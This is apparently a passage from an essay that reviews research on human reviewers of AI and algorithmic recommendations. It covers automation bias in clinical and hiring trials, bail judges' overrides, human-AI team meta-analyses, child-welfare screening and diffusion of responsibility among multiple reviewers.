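Judging first did not help. In the last block, those who judged first finished with 52 per cent correct, against 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their unaided classifications were not significantly worse than before, so on balance they were replacing correct answers with incorrect ones. However, with 24 people in each group, the gap is a little under two standard errors, and the mismatched pictures make that block harder to interpret, so these results do not firmly establish that judging first did harm.

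Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. Even when the researchers asked directly about changes, only 18 did so.

These physicians were not rubber stamps, however. They rejected 58 per cent of the recommendations in the block where all were wrong, but somewhere between 10 and 21 per cent of the correct ones in the first block. They could tell the difference to some extent, and whether that is good enough depends on how often the system errs. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of right ones that he mistakenly rejects. With two possible answers, review improves on the system only if

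*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If we use the physicians' rates and assume that they stay constant, review reduces errors overall only when the system is wrong more than about 14 to 26 per cent of the time. This fits the trial, in which participants did worse than the AI when it was 90 per cent accurate and better than it in every later block. An organisation would presumably hesitate to buy a system with such a high error rate.

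Some errors cannot be seen in any single case. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied hiring decisions by 528 people in the United States, whom they found online rather than among professional recruiters. Each participant had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for a job. Four candidates, two White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, had similarly good résumés, and the fifth was plainly unqualified.

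Participants showed no significant racial preference when they worked without AI or with an unbiased AI. When the AI recommended only the White candidates for well-paid jobs, participants chose a White majority about 90 per cent of the time, and when it recommended only the non-White candidates, they favoured those candidates just as strongly. Every participant also saw recommendations with a milder bias, its strength modelled on real language models, and their choices in that case did not differ significantly from the AI's. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor were influenced by them in some conditions.

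Each of these choices is defensible on its own, since a recommendation is a reasonable way to break a tie between two equally good candidates. The discrimination appears only when someone adds up hundreds of decisions, which a reviewer who sees only one set of résumés cannot do, however attentive he is. This result supports Green's proposal to move oversight from individuals to institutions better than the medical trials do. It is also a good reason to have an overseer watch a system's results over months, as Gaube and colleagues recommended.

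Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. Those physicians named the right diagnosis first in 76 per cent of cases, compared with 91 per cent for the other group.

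If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the misled group still got about 62 per cent of the others right. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it shows the harm of bad advice compared with good advice, but not whether the misled physicians would have done better alone. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, incorrect AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline.

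*Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which suggests that experience offers some protection. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from 80 to 20 per cent and that of very experienced radiologists, who did best, from 82 to 46 per cent.

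### Why a competent reviewer goes along

One explanation is anchoring. People who see an answer first tend to start from it and adjust too little. If anchoring were the main problem, having reviewers judge before they see the system's answer should solve it. The heart-sound trial is evidence against anchoring being the main problem, at least for that task.

A better explanation for that trial may be that the physicians drew a sensible conclusion from bad information. Suppose a physician is right 80 per cent of the time and believes that the AI is right 96 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, she should conclude that the AI is right in about six of every seven disagreements. Judging first makes her notice a disagreement, but it gives her no reason to resolve it in her own favour. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest something similar. By the third block, their participants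 had become less confident in their unaided judgement, although their accuracy had not fallen. Their trust in the AI didn't fall significantly until the fourth block.

A separate problem is that reviewers become less vigilant when a system is usually right. Suppose one in 200 of the agency's recommendations is wrong and a worker handles thirty claims a day. He will meet an error about once every seven working days, and on the other days his checking will find nothing. Most experiments don't reproduce such a low error rate. Half of the AI's answers in the heart-sound trial were wrong, as were half of the recommendations available to the misled physicians in Pakistan. Participants in those studies had many more chances to become suspicious than a benefits worker would, so the studies may understate the share of errors that people miss at work.

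The third mechanism is loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They are especially concerned about AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and ask a person to approve some of them. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and the person who keeps approving its requests gradually stops paying attention. Because he no longer does the work, he also loses the knowledge he would need to step in. If Tully's agency bought an agent that read files, phoned employers and drafted decisions, a worker who joined the following year might have the authority to overrule it without ever having learned to decide a claim from scratch.

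They add that retraining agents on these approvals could make the problem worse by rewarding whatever tired reviewers approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the slogan suggests. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment. Some of the research they cite is about people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, and reviewing someone else's work may affect skill differently. Their evidence on overseers comes largely from programmers, who report that supervising coding agents is stultifying and who tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. People might also adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a plan that the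 user must keep in mind. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to cope with it.

Finally, an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

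Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and the other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes.

The researchers' own figures only partly support their claim. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30 per cent of the time if they had seen its reasoning, and 25 to 31 per cent of the time if they had seen little more than its answer. With a ranked list, they gave its wrong top answer 63 to 80 per cent of the time. Seeing the reasoning therefore helped radiologists reject mistakes much more than a list did, but no more than a bare answer did. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, which must account for some of the gain. The reasoning made no significant difference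 in cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats, although it did have an advantage across all the cases after the researchers adjusted statistically for GPT-4's accuracy.

Radiologists followed the diagnosis about as often when its explanation was wrong as when it was correct, which suggests that they were not checking the reasoning. In another study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced physicians benefited from a model's suggestions, but they benefited much less when its answers were biased, and further step-by-step reasoning did not restore the benefit.

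### Remedies that have worked

Researchers who study interfaces and training can fairly reply that most of these experiments tested poor designs. If reviewers defer because they overestimate the system, a designer could tell them when to doubt it.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether cues about ChatGPT's reliability improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored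 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging, because the cues gave reviewers a reason to distrust a particular answer, which the heart-sound participants lacked. But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers planted the errors in one model's recommendations, so the other models were not especially likely to share them. Real errors may be common to several models, and then the light would be green when it should be red. For example, three more systems that couldn't read Tully's attachment would all have approved her refusal.

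The evidence on cognitive forcing is now mixed. Green counted it among the more promising ideas, citing experiments in which it improved people's use of algorithms, and Mitchell and colleagues also recommend it. The heart-sound trial is a serious counterexample, but it was small and involved an isolated task, and its participants had heard that the AI was almost always right. Judging first may work better when reviewers have good reason to trust themselves, such as information the system lacks. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it might also preserve reviewers' skills, though they did not test this. However, people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

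Wilson and colleagues found tentative evidence that a short exercise can help. Participants who took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before choosing candidates were up to 13 per cent more likely to pick people who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend organisational measures, including enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They expect no single measure to be enough. Their best argument for breaks and rotation is that these work even if the reviewer doesn't realise his attention is failing, whereas an on-screen warning works only if someone reads it.

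Green accepts that some improvement in reviewers' performance is likely and leaves open how much is possible. He doesn't quite make the stronger claim that nothing can improve it, which would be wrong. However, the successful trials haven't shown that any remedy still works after months of routine use.

### From the laboratory to the office

A benefits worker could be better or worse at catching errors than a participant in an experiment. He knows the rules, may have seen hundreds of similar claims and can learn how the system usually behaves. But he is also tired and has a queue of claims to get through, and the errors he has to catch are rarer. Schlicker and colleagues expect real conditions to make oversight harder.

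The evidence on whether experience helps reviewers is inconsistent. Experience reduced the damage by more than a third in the mammography experiment but made no difference in the heart-sound trial. In Wilson's study, people who had hired staff before were no better at resisting the biased recommendations.

Studies of specialists also suggest that reviewers do not always believe what the screen shows. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans as part of their standard workflow. They misdiagnosed 20.6 per cent of the severe cases of aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. When helped by an AI that correctly flagged every severe case, they misdiagnosed only slightly fewer. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists who gained nothing on average from AI assistance because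 they gave it too little weight.

Both results are reasons not to predict how professionals will behave from experiments in which participants deferred too much. Neither shows that specialists are good at catching a system's errors, since the cardiologists were ignoring an AI that was right. The laboratory evidence shows that intelligent, trained people can miss a large share of wrong recommendations even when they are able to spot them, but an agency can't infer from it what share its own staff would miss.

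A trial in a working agency could test whether reviewers can reliably catch the system's errors. It would use real claims, with the errors the system actually makes, and assign them at random to three groups of workers. The first group would decide claims without a recommendation, the second would review recommendations under ordinary conditions, and the third would review them with everything defenders of oversight ask for, including time, training and freedom from penalties. A separate panel would decide a random sample of the claims from scratch, without seeing the system's recommendations or the workers' decisions. The agency could measure the system's own accuracy by comparing its recorded recommendations with the panel's decisions, so it wouldn't have to let the system refuse anyone on its own.

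Green's empirical claim would be false for that kind of work if the well-supported workers caught most of the wrong recommendations and rejected few of the right ones, so that they beat both the system and the workers who decided unaided. If they did no better than either the workers under ordinary conditions or the system alone, the defenders could no longer blame a lack of resources. The trial would need to last at least a year, because workers who catch the errors in the first month might miss them in the twelfth.

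## The view that human overrides often make decisions worse

Many economists and decision researchers think human overrides often do harm, even though experiments in which reviewers accept wrong recommendations seem to favor more disagreement. A reviewer who rejects more recommendations will also reject more correct ones, and most of a good system's recommendations are correct. On this view, Joan Tully's refusal is a poor guide to policy. Her worker should have overridden the system, but a worker who overrides on every hunch may do more damage than one who always agrees. The best evidence for this view comes from a court where judges often overrode the system.

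### Sixty-two bail judges

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases handled by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. The law there lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again.

The judge receives a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for each kind of misconduct, and a recommendation. The scores come from a simple points system based on facts such as age and criminal record. The report also contains facts that the algorithm does not use, such as the details of the charge and whether the defendant is homeless. The algorithm recommends detention for about 16 per cent of defendants. Judges overrode 54 per cent of these recommendations and 12 per cent of the recommendations to release.

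A judge might override simply because she is more lenient than the people who designed the algorithm, and that says nothing about her skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she releases 80 defendants in every 100, the benchmark is the 80 with the lowest scores. Let *M* be the misconduct rate among the people she releases and *A* the rate among the people the algorithm would release in the same number. Her discretion makes decisions less accurate if

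*M* − *A* > 0.

The algorithm's 80 include some people she detained, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. The researchers dealt with this by using the court's rota, which assigns judges to defendants almost at random within a shift, so all the judges see a similar mix of people. For defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone, to estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group, including people whom some judges detained. Repeating this at different scores gave them a benchmark for every judge.

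An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. On average, discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent.

Simple arithmetic shows how the comparison with chance could be true. The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 per cent if the judges had released everyone. These figures imply that only about 9 per cent of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, so on average the judges detained safer people than they released. The 9 per cent is rough, because an error of one point in the 14.7 per cent estimate would move it by about six points. The 69 per cent is also uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points,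 compared with 6 points for the finding that 90 per cent did worse than the algorithm.

Judges would have had trouble noticing any of this. Defendants they released against the algorithm's advice committed misconduct 14.8 percentage points more often than those they released in line with it, but most committed none, so a judge reviewing her lenient overrides would mostly see successes. Overly harsh decisions, as McKay noted, don't come to light.

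The judges do not seem to have done worse because they were pursuing some other goal. The result barely changed when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm in every subgroup they examined by race, age, education and severity of charge. The judges were not trading accuracy for racial fairness either, because the more accurate ones also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally.

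A better objection is that these judges had little chance to learn anything the algorithm didn't know. They generally made their decision before the hearing, based on the report. The hearings took place by video, usually lasted less than five minutes and rarely included a question to the defendant. The study is therefore strong evidence against overrides based on a quick reading of a file, but weaker evidence about overrides by people who gather new information, such as a benefits worker who phones the claimant.

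Other research mostly supports this view. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that hiring managers with high override rates made worse hires. They also cite a study that found no measurable justification for most of the cases in which doctors departed from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat. But another finding they cite is that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they know more.

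### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. Stronger and weaker judges overrode it about equally often and for defendants with similar records, so counting overrides would not have shown which judges were stronger. Experience, politics and a background as a prosecutor made no clear difference, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the stronger judges.

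The groups seem to have differed in how they used facts the algorithm lacked. The researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions from only the facts the algorithm used. The two groups' predicted decisions were about equally good, and both were slightly worse than the algorithm's. The judges' actual decisions, which also reflected anything else they considered, were better than predicted for the stronger group and worse for the weaker one.

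Weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They set cash bail more often, which requires guessing what a defendant can afford. They also overreacted to shocking cases. After they handled the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges showed no such reaction. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, and less on race.

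These comparisons are uncertain because the estimates for individual judges are noisy. The researchers counted a judge as stronger if the probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90 per cent, so the group probably includes some judges who did worse. Still, the differences in skill seem to be real. A judge who looked one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

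The researchers conclude that no single rule on overrides suits everyone. They suggest training judges to look for the useful facts, constraining the weakest judges and adding the useful facts to the algorithm. The last suggestion seriously challenges the case for discretion. If a doctor's letter matters, Tully's agency could add a box for it to the form, and the system would weigh every letter the same way. The worker would then have an advantage only with facts that nobody had thought to ask about.

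### Teams of people and AI

The bail court example covers only one setting and one simple algorithm, but *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Differences are given as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the combination did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

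The average result depends on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination outperformed both when people were better (an effect size of 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (an effect size of 0.54). One experiment in the analysis found both patterns using the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

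Older systems might explain this result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the shortfall disappears when only the experiments from 2022 and 2023 are analysed. But it has since reappeared with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) reported in *AutoAnalysis* on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

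The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and the human checks were small. Whether the human or the AI performs better is known only after the experiment, whereas an organisation has to choose in advance. Still, two largely separate sets of studies found that people usually do better with AI, and that when the AI alone outperforms people, adding a person often doesn't improve the result.

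Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. The finding was exploratory, but it suggests an alternative to having people review AI recommendations. Tully's worker could assess the attachments while the system handles the typed fields, instead of both judging the whole claim.

### When the reviewer is weaker than the system

If the system is better than its reviewer, a disagreement is more likely to be the reviewer's mistake. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *TheoPhysEval*, which tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and their own solutions, and a typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under three dollars each.

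Astra's score looked lower at first because the researchers had marked several more answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected these, Astra's answer turned out to be right in each of those cases. Only one of the answers first marked wrong in that test was actually wrong.

If the specialists had been reviewers with the power to override, they would have replaced several right answers with wrong ones, and anyone reading the record would have seen conscientious experts correcting a machine. They had authority, expertise and plenty of time. The errors were caught by a second look at both solutions, which was possible because someone could work out each problem again. Bail judges and benefits workers rarely have an answer they can check this way.

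The same specialists would have been useful reviewers of a weaker system. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 solved only 21 of the problems in the same test, and some of the weaker models' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert. For example, GLM used five-dimensional formulas in a four-dimensional problem. A policy on overrides that works for one model may therefore be wrong for its successor, even with the same reviewers.

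Reviewers need not always defer to a stronger system when they disagree with it. The physicists' disagreements were valuable because they exposed errors in the answer key. A weaker reviewer can still help by pointing out a disagreement, as long as this leads to an investigation and doesn't automatically replace the answer.

### Screeners who noticed a fault

The best evidence on the other side comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them risk scores from 1 to 20. If the system predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed some wrong data into the scores, often by recording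 a zero in place of actual history.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low, and about 30 per cent of the others. They seem to have been right to do so, since more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families.

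The workers did less well when the fault exaggerated the risk. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory, and still investigated 57 per cent of those that should not have had the label. The lower rate means they were probably noticing some of the errors.

Staff were paying some attention to the score, because the share of the highest-risk cases they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent after the county introduced the tool. This is evidence against the explanation that workers never looked at the score and were reacting only to families' real circumstances, which would have produced much the same pattern.

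De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers heard the call themselves, could look up the correct records, and had learned to make these decisions before there was a score. The researchers wonder whether later recruits would do as well.

This study doesn't contradict the one on bail. The workers corrected a broken score towards the one the same algorithm would have given with the right data. This shows that people can catch a fault, but not that they can outperform an algorithm that is working properly. In a 2022 version of the bail study, Angelova and colleagues make the related point that the hotline research cannot measure how much discretion changed the accuracy of decisions. But faults do occur in practice, and an agency that removed its reviewers because the system did better in tests would lack this protection when its data feed broke.

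Later research on child welfare examines whether overrides make decisions fairer. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports that a study of the Allegheny tool found that following its predictions would have produced racially biased decisions, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding the tool. A field experiment, *Better Together?* (2025), seems to show the reverse, because giving workers access to an algorithm reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low risk scores.

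Both findings can be true because the Allegheny research compares workers who have a tool with the tool alone, while the field experiment compares them with workers who have no tool. The workers and the tool may each correct some of the other's bias. Neither finding establishes that individual decisions were more accurate, since an agency can narrow a gap between groups by investigating the wrong families in both. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in disparities after Allegheny introduced its tool.

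Defenders of human review can also point to breast screening. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026, radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. This is an impressive result for people working with AI in routine care, but the trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it cannot isolate what the radiologists contributed. They may have caught many of the AI's errors, or overruled it so often when it was right that it would have done better without them. Both possibilities are consistent with the pooled experiments, where people with AI usually beat people alone.

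### When an override adds value

The two sides' evidence is easier to reconcile once we consider what each reviewer knew. When there are only two possible answers, reviewers improve on the system only if they correct more errors than they introduce, so more than half of their overrides must be right, as the arithmetic on the heart-sound trial showed. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general version of this condition and applies it to seven medical studies. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how often clinicians were right when they kept their own answer after the AI disagreed.

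| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk in endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

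In the four studies where the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians alone, most overrides were wrong, and the clinicians lowered the AI's accuracy. In the three where the clinicians were at least slightly better, most overrides were right, and clinicians using the AI were more accurate than either alone. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, whose errors may not resemble real ones. Overrides were most often right in the two studies that used real systems, for colorectal lesions and spinal X-rays.

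A reviewer who is worse than the system on average can still be right when he overrides it, if he does so only when he has relevant information it lacks. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts whether a man will go to the cinema, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula, even someone who is usually worse at predicting. The danger is that people see such exceptions where there are none. Campagner and colleagues describe their condition as finding real exceptions more often than imagining them.

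Tully's claim shows how strong new evidence must be to justify an override. The system's estimate of an 82 per cent chance that she is ineligible equals odds of about 4.6 to 1. The agency's threshold of 70 per cent equals odds of about 2.3 to 1. Suppose that, among claimants with her score, eligible people are twice as likely as ineligible people to have a doctor's letter like hers. The letter would then halve the odds and bring her just below the threshold, so the agency would pay her under its own rule. A specific letter about epilepsy and night work is probably much stronger evidence than that. A missing telephone number shouldn't change the odds if it is about equally common in both groups. The weaker bail judges also had extra facts, but seem to have given weight to the wrong ones.

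An override therefore improves a decision when the reviewer has relevant information that the system lacks and gives it roughly the right weight. The hotline workers had the correct records and used them. Tully's worker had the letter but didn't open it. Most of the bail judges had some extra information and used it badly. In the physics test, the specialists had only their own calculations and no relevant facts that Astra couldn't access.

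The rule that half of the overrides must be right assumes that all errors are equally bad. Tully's agency uses a threshold of 70 per cent, which implies that wrongly refusing someone is more than twice as bad as wrongly paying someone. By that standard, changing "Refuse" to "Pay" is worthwhile if more than 30 per cent of the people concerned are eligible, whereas changing "Pay" to "Refuse" is worthwhile only if more than 70 per cent are ineligible. An agency could reasonably make it easier to override in a claimant's favour than against her.

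### Reasons for a person that don't depend on accuracy

Accuracy is a fair test of bail decisions in this city because the law gives judges a single, measurable aim. Angelova and colleagues warn that their approach is hard to apply to sentencing, which has several aims. If people disagree about what a decision is for, showing that the algorithm predicts better settles only part of the argument.

People may also want a hearing for its own sake. Tully might reasonably want to tell someone why she left her job and get an answer from a person who has listened, even if this makes the agency's decisions no more accurate. That is a respectable reason to involve a person, but it doesn't justify every arrangement that includes one. The bail judges made up their minds before the defendant appeared on the screen, so defendants had little real hearing to lose if those decisions were automated.

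A hearing also doesn't require unlimited discretion. A worker could talk to Tully, record the medical evidence and have the system reassess the claim with the new facts. Tully would then have been heard without the worker's hunches playing any part. But the hearing would be as symbolic as the signature unless what she said could change the result.

### What would settle the dispute

The two sides disagree about what happens when reviewer and system differ, so researchers should study those cases. For six months, a benefits agency could provisionally pay every claim on which the worker and the system disagreed, so that no one was refused unfairly, and have a separate team investigate each one in full. Before learning the result, the worker would have to say which fact, if any, the system had lacked.

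The sceptics would be right about that agency if its overrides fell short of the 30 and 70 per cent marks even when workers had named a new fact. If those overrides met the marks and the ones based on general impressions didn't, the agency should allow the first kind and restrict the second. It should also test whether the system does as well as the workers once it is given the new facts. If so, the agency needs a form that collects those facts more than it needs discretion.

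Breast screening needs a different study, one that compares radiologists who use AI with the AI's own decisions about whom to recall. Radiologists would also read the same scans separately, so that no woman depended on the AI alone. Until someone does that study, the Swedish result is a good reason to give radiologists AI, but it doesn't show how much the radiologists contribute.

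## Whether a team checks a recommendation or spreads the responsibility for it

An override is useful only if someone has noticed a fact that the system missed. Three employees at Joan Tully's agency could have noticed her doctor's letter, and none of them opened it. When more people, or a machine, share in a decision, each person feels less responsible for it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it has long given them a reason to doubt that each added reviewer is the extra chance to catch a mistake that organisations expect.

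### How three checks can amount to none

Suppose one worker catches half of the system's errors. If a second, equally good worker checks the same claims without knowing the first one's decisions, and the agency investigates whenever either objects, together they will catch 75 per cent. A third would raise this to 87.5 per cent. Each extra reviewer will also object to some correct recommendations, but the gain is still large.

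The calculation assumes that each worker tries as hard as he would alone. If each worker's catch rate falls from 50 to 30 per cent because he knows the other is checking too, the pair will catch 51 per cent, and the agency will be paying a second worker for almost no gain. If the rate falls to 25 per cent, the pair will catch only 44 per cent, less than one careful worker would catch alone. The calculation also assumes that the two workers miss different errors, but if both their screens put the attachments under a tab, the workers will tend to miss the same letters.

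Tully's reviewers work in sequence, and each has a reason to check less carefully because others also review the case. The front-line worker can tell himself that he only prepares the case, because someone senior signs the letter. The supervisor sees that the worker's choice matches the system's recommendation and may count this as two opinions, although the worker may only have repeated the recommendation. The head of claims trusts the file because it comes with a cover sheet. The managers above him never see a claim and trust the process, partly because it has three stages.

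Each person's belief is reasonable, because it would be correct if the others did what the procedure assumes, and nobody in the chain can see that they didn't. Adding a fourth signer would give the other three another reason to check less carefully.

### What groups did in experiments

Most experiments on this question have people decide together rather than one after another. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked 326 people in the United States to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants read a short profile of each defendant and saw a prediction from COMPAS, the tool at issue in the *Loomis* case. Ninety-three people decided alone. The other 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three, who talked in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer. Everyone began with practice cases, in which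 COMPAS got three out of eight wrong, and then earned 40 cents for each correct prediction in the six main cases.

Groups followed COMPAS's recommendation in 73 per cent of cases, and individuals in 60 per cent. Groups followed it more often than individuals when it was right (76 per cent against 63), but also when it was wrong (68 against 53). Individuals followed right recommendations 10 points more often than wrong ones, and groups 8 points more often. Discussing a case made people more likely to agree with COMPAS but no better at telling when they should. Accuracy was about the same, at 58 per cent for groups and 55 for individuals. COMPAS alone was right in about 57 per cent of the pool of cases the researchers drew from.

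In the chat logs, Chiang and colleagues found groups that used the AI to settle arguments. "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine," one participant wrote.

Breaking ties in this way could account for the whole difference. Suppose each member is inclined to follow COMPAS 60 per cent of the time, as individuals did, groups of three go with their majority, and pairs who disagree defer to the machine. With the experiment's mix of pairs and threes, groups would then follow COMPAS about 74 per cent of the time, which is almost exactly what they did. The match may be partly luck, since people who read the same profile won't form independent opinions. But the result needn't come from laziness, because conscientious people who have to agree on an answer can defer to a machine more often as a group than they would alone.

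Groups did have some advantages. Individuals were 14 points less accurate about Black defendants than about White ones, while for groups the gap was under 2 points. Groups whose members had judged defendants differently in an earlier test relied on COMPAS less, although they were no more accurate. Assignment to group or individual work was not fully random, because 22 of the people who worked alone had been due to join a group that never formed.

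Pairs did no better than individuals in a cockpit simulation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared 48 students working alone with 48 two-person crews on the simulated flight tasks described earlier, with a fallible monitoring aid and gauges that were always right. In each crew, a "pilot" steered and pressed the buttons while a "co-pilot" helped watch the gauges and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong directives, and neither figure differed significantly between crews and individuals.

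If two people had watched independently and each had missed 31 per cent of the unannounced events, both would have missed only about 10 per cent of them. Doing multiplication probably took up some of the second person's attention. But Skitka also cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Psychologists call this social loafing, and it can occur without automation.

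Only instructions that explained the problem helped the students. Telling them that they must verify the aid's directives made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each directive. Students who learned about automation bias and the errors it causes followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could verify the directives. The training did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

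A newer study found that groups relied on AI less than individuals did. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated chatbot that was right about 13 of them. Twenty-two students worked alone with the chatbot, and the rest formed six groups of four. Groups were less likely than individuals to abandon a correct first answer for the chatbot's wrong one. They got 75 to 79 per cent of their final answers right, compared with 69 per cent for individuals, which was about the same as the chatbot. The study had only six groups, and their lead over the chatbot was not statistically significant.

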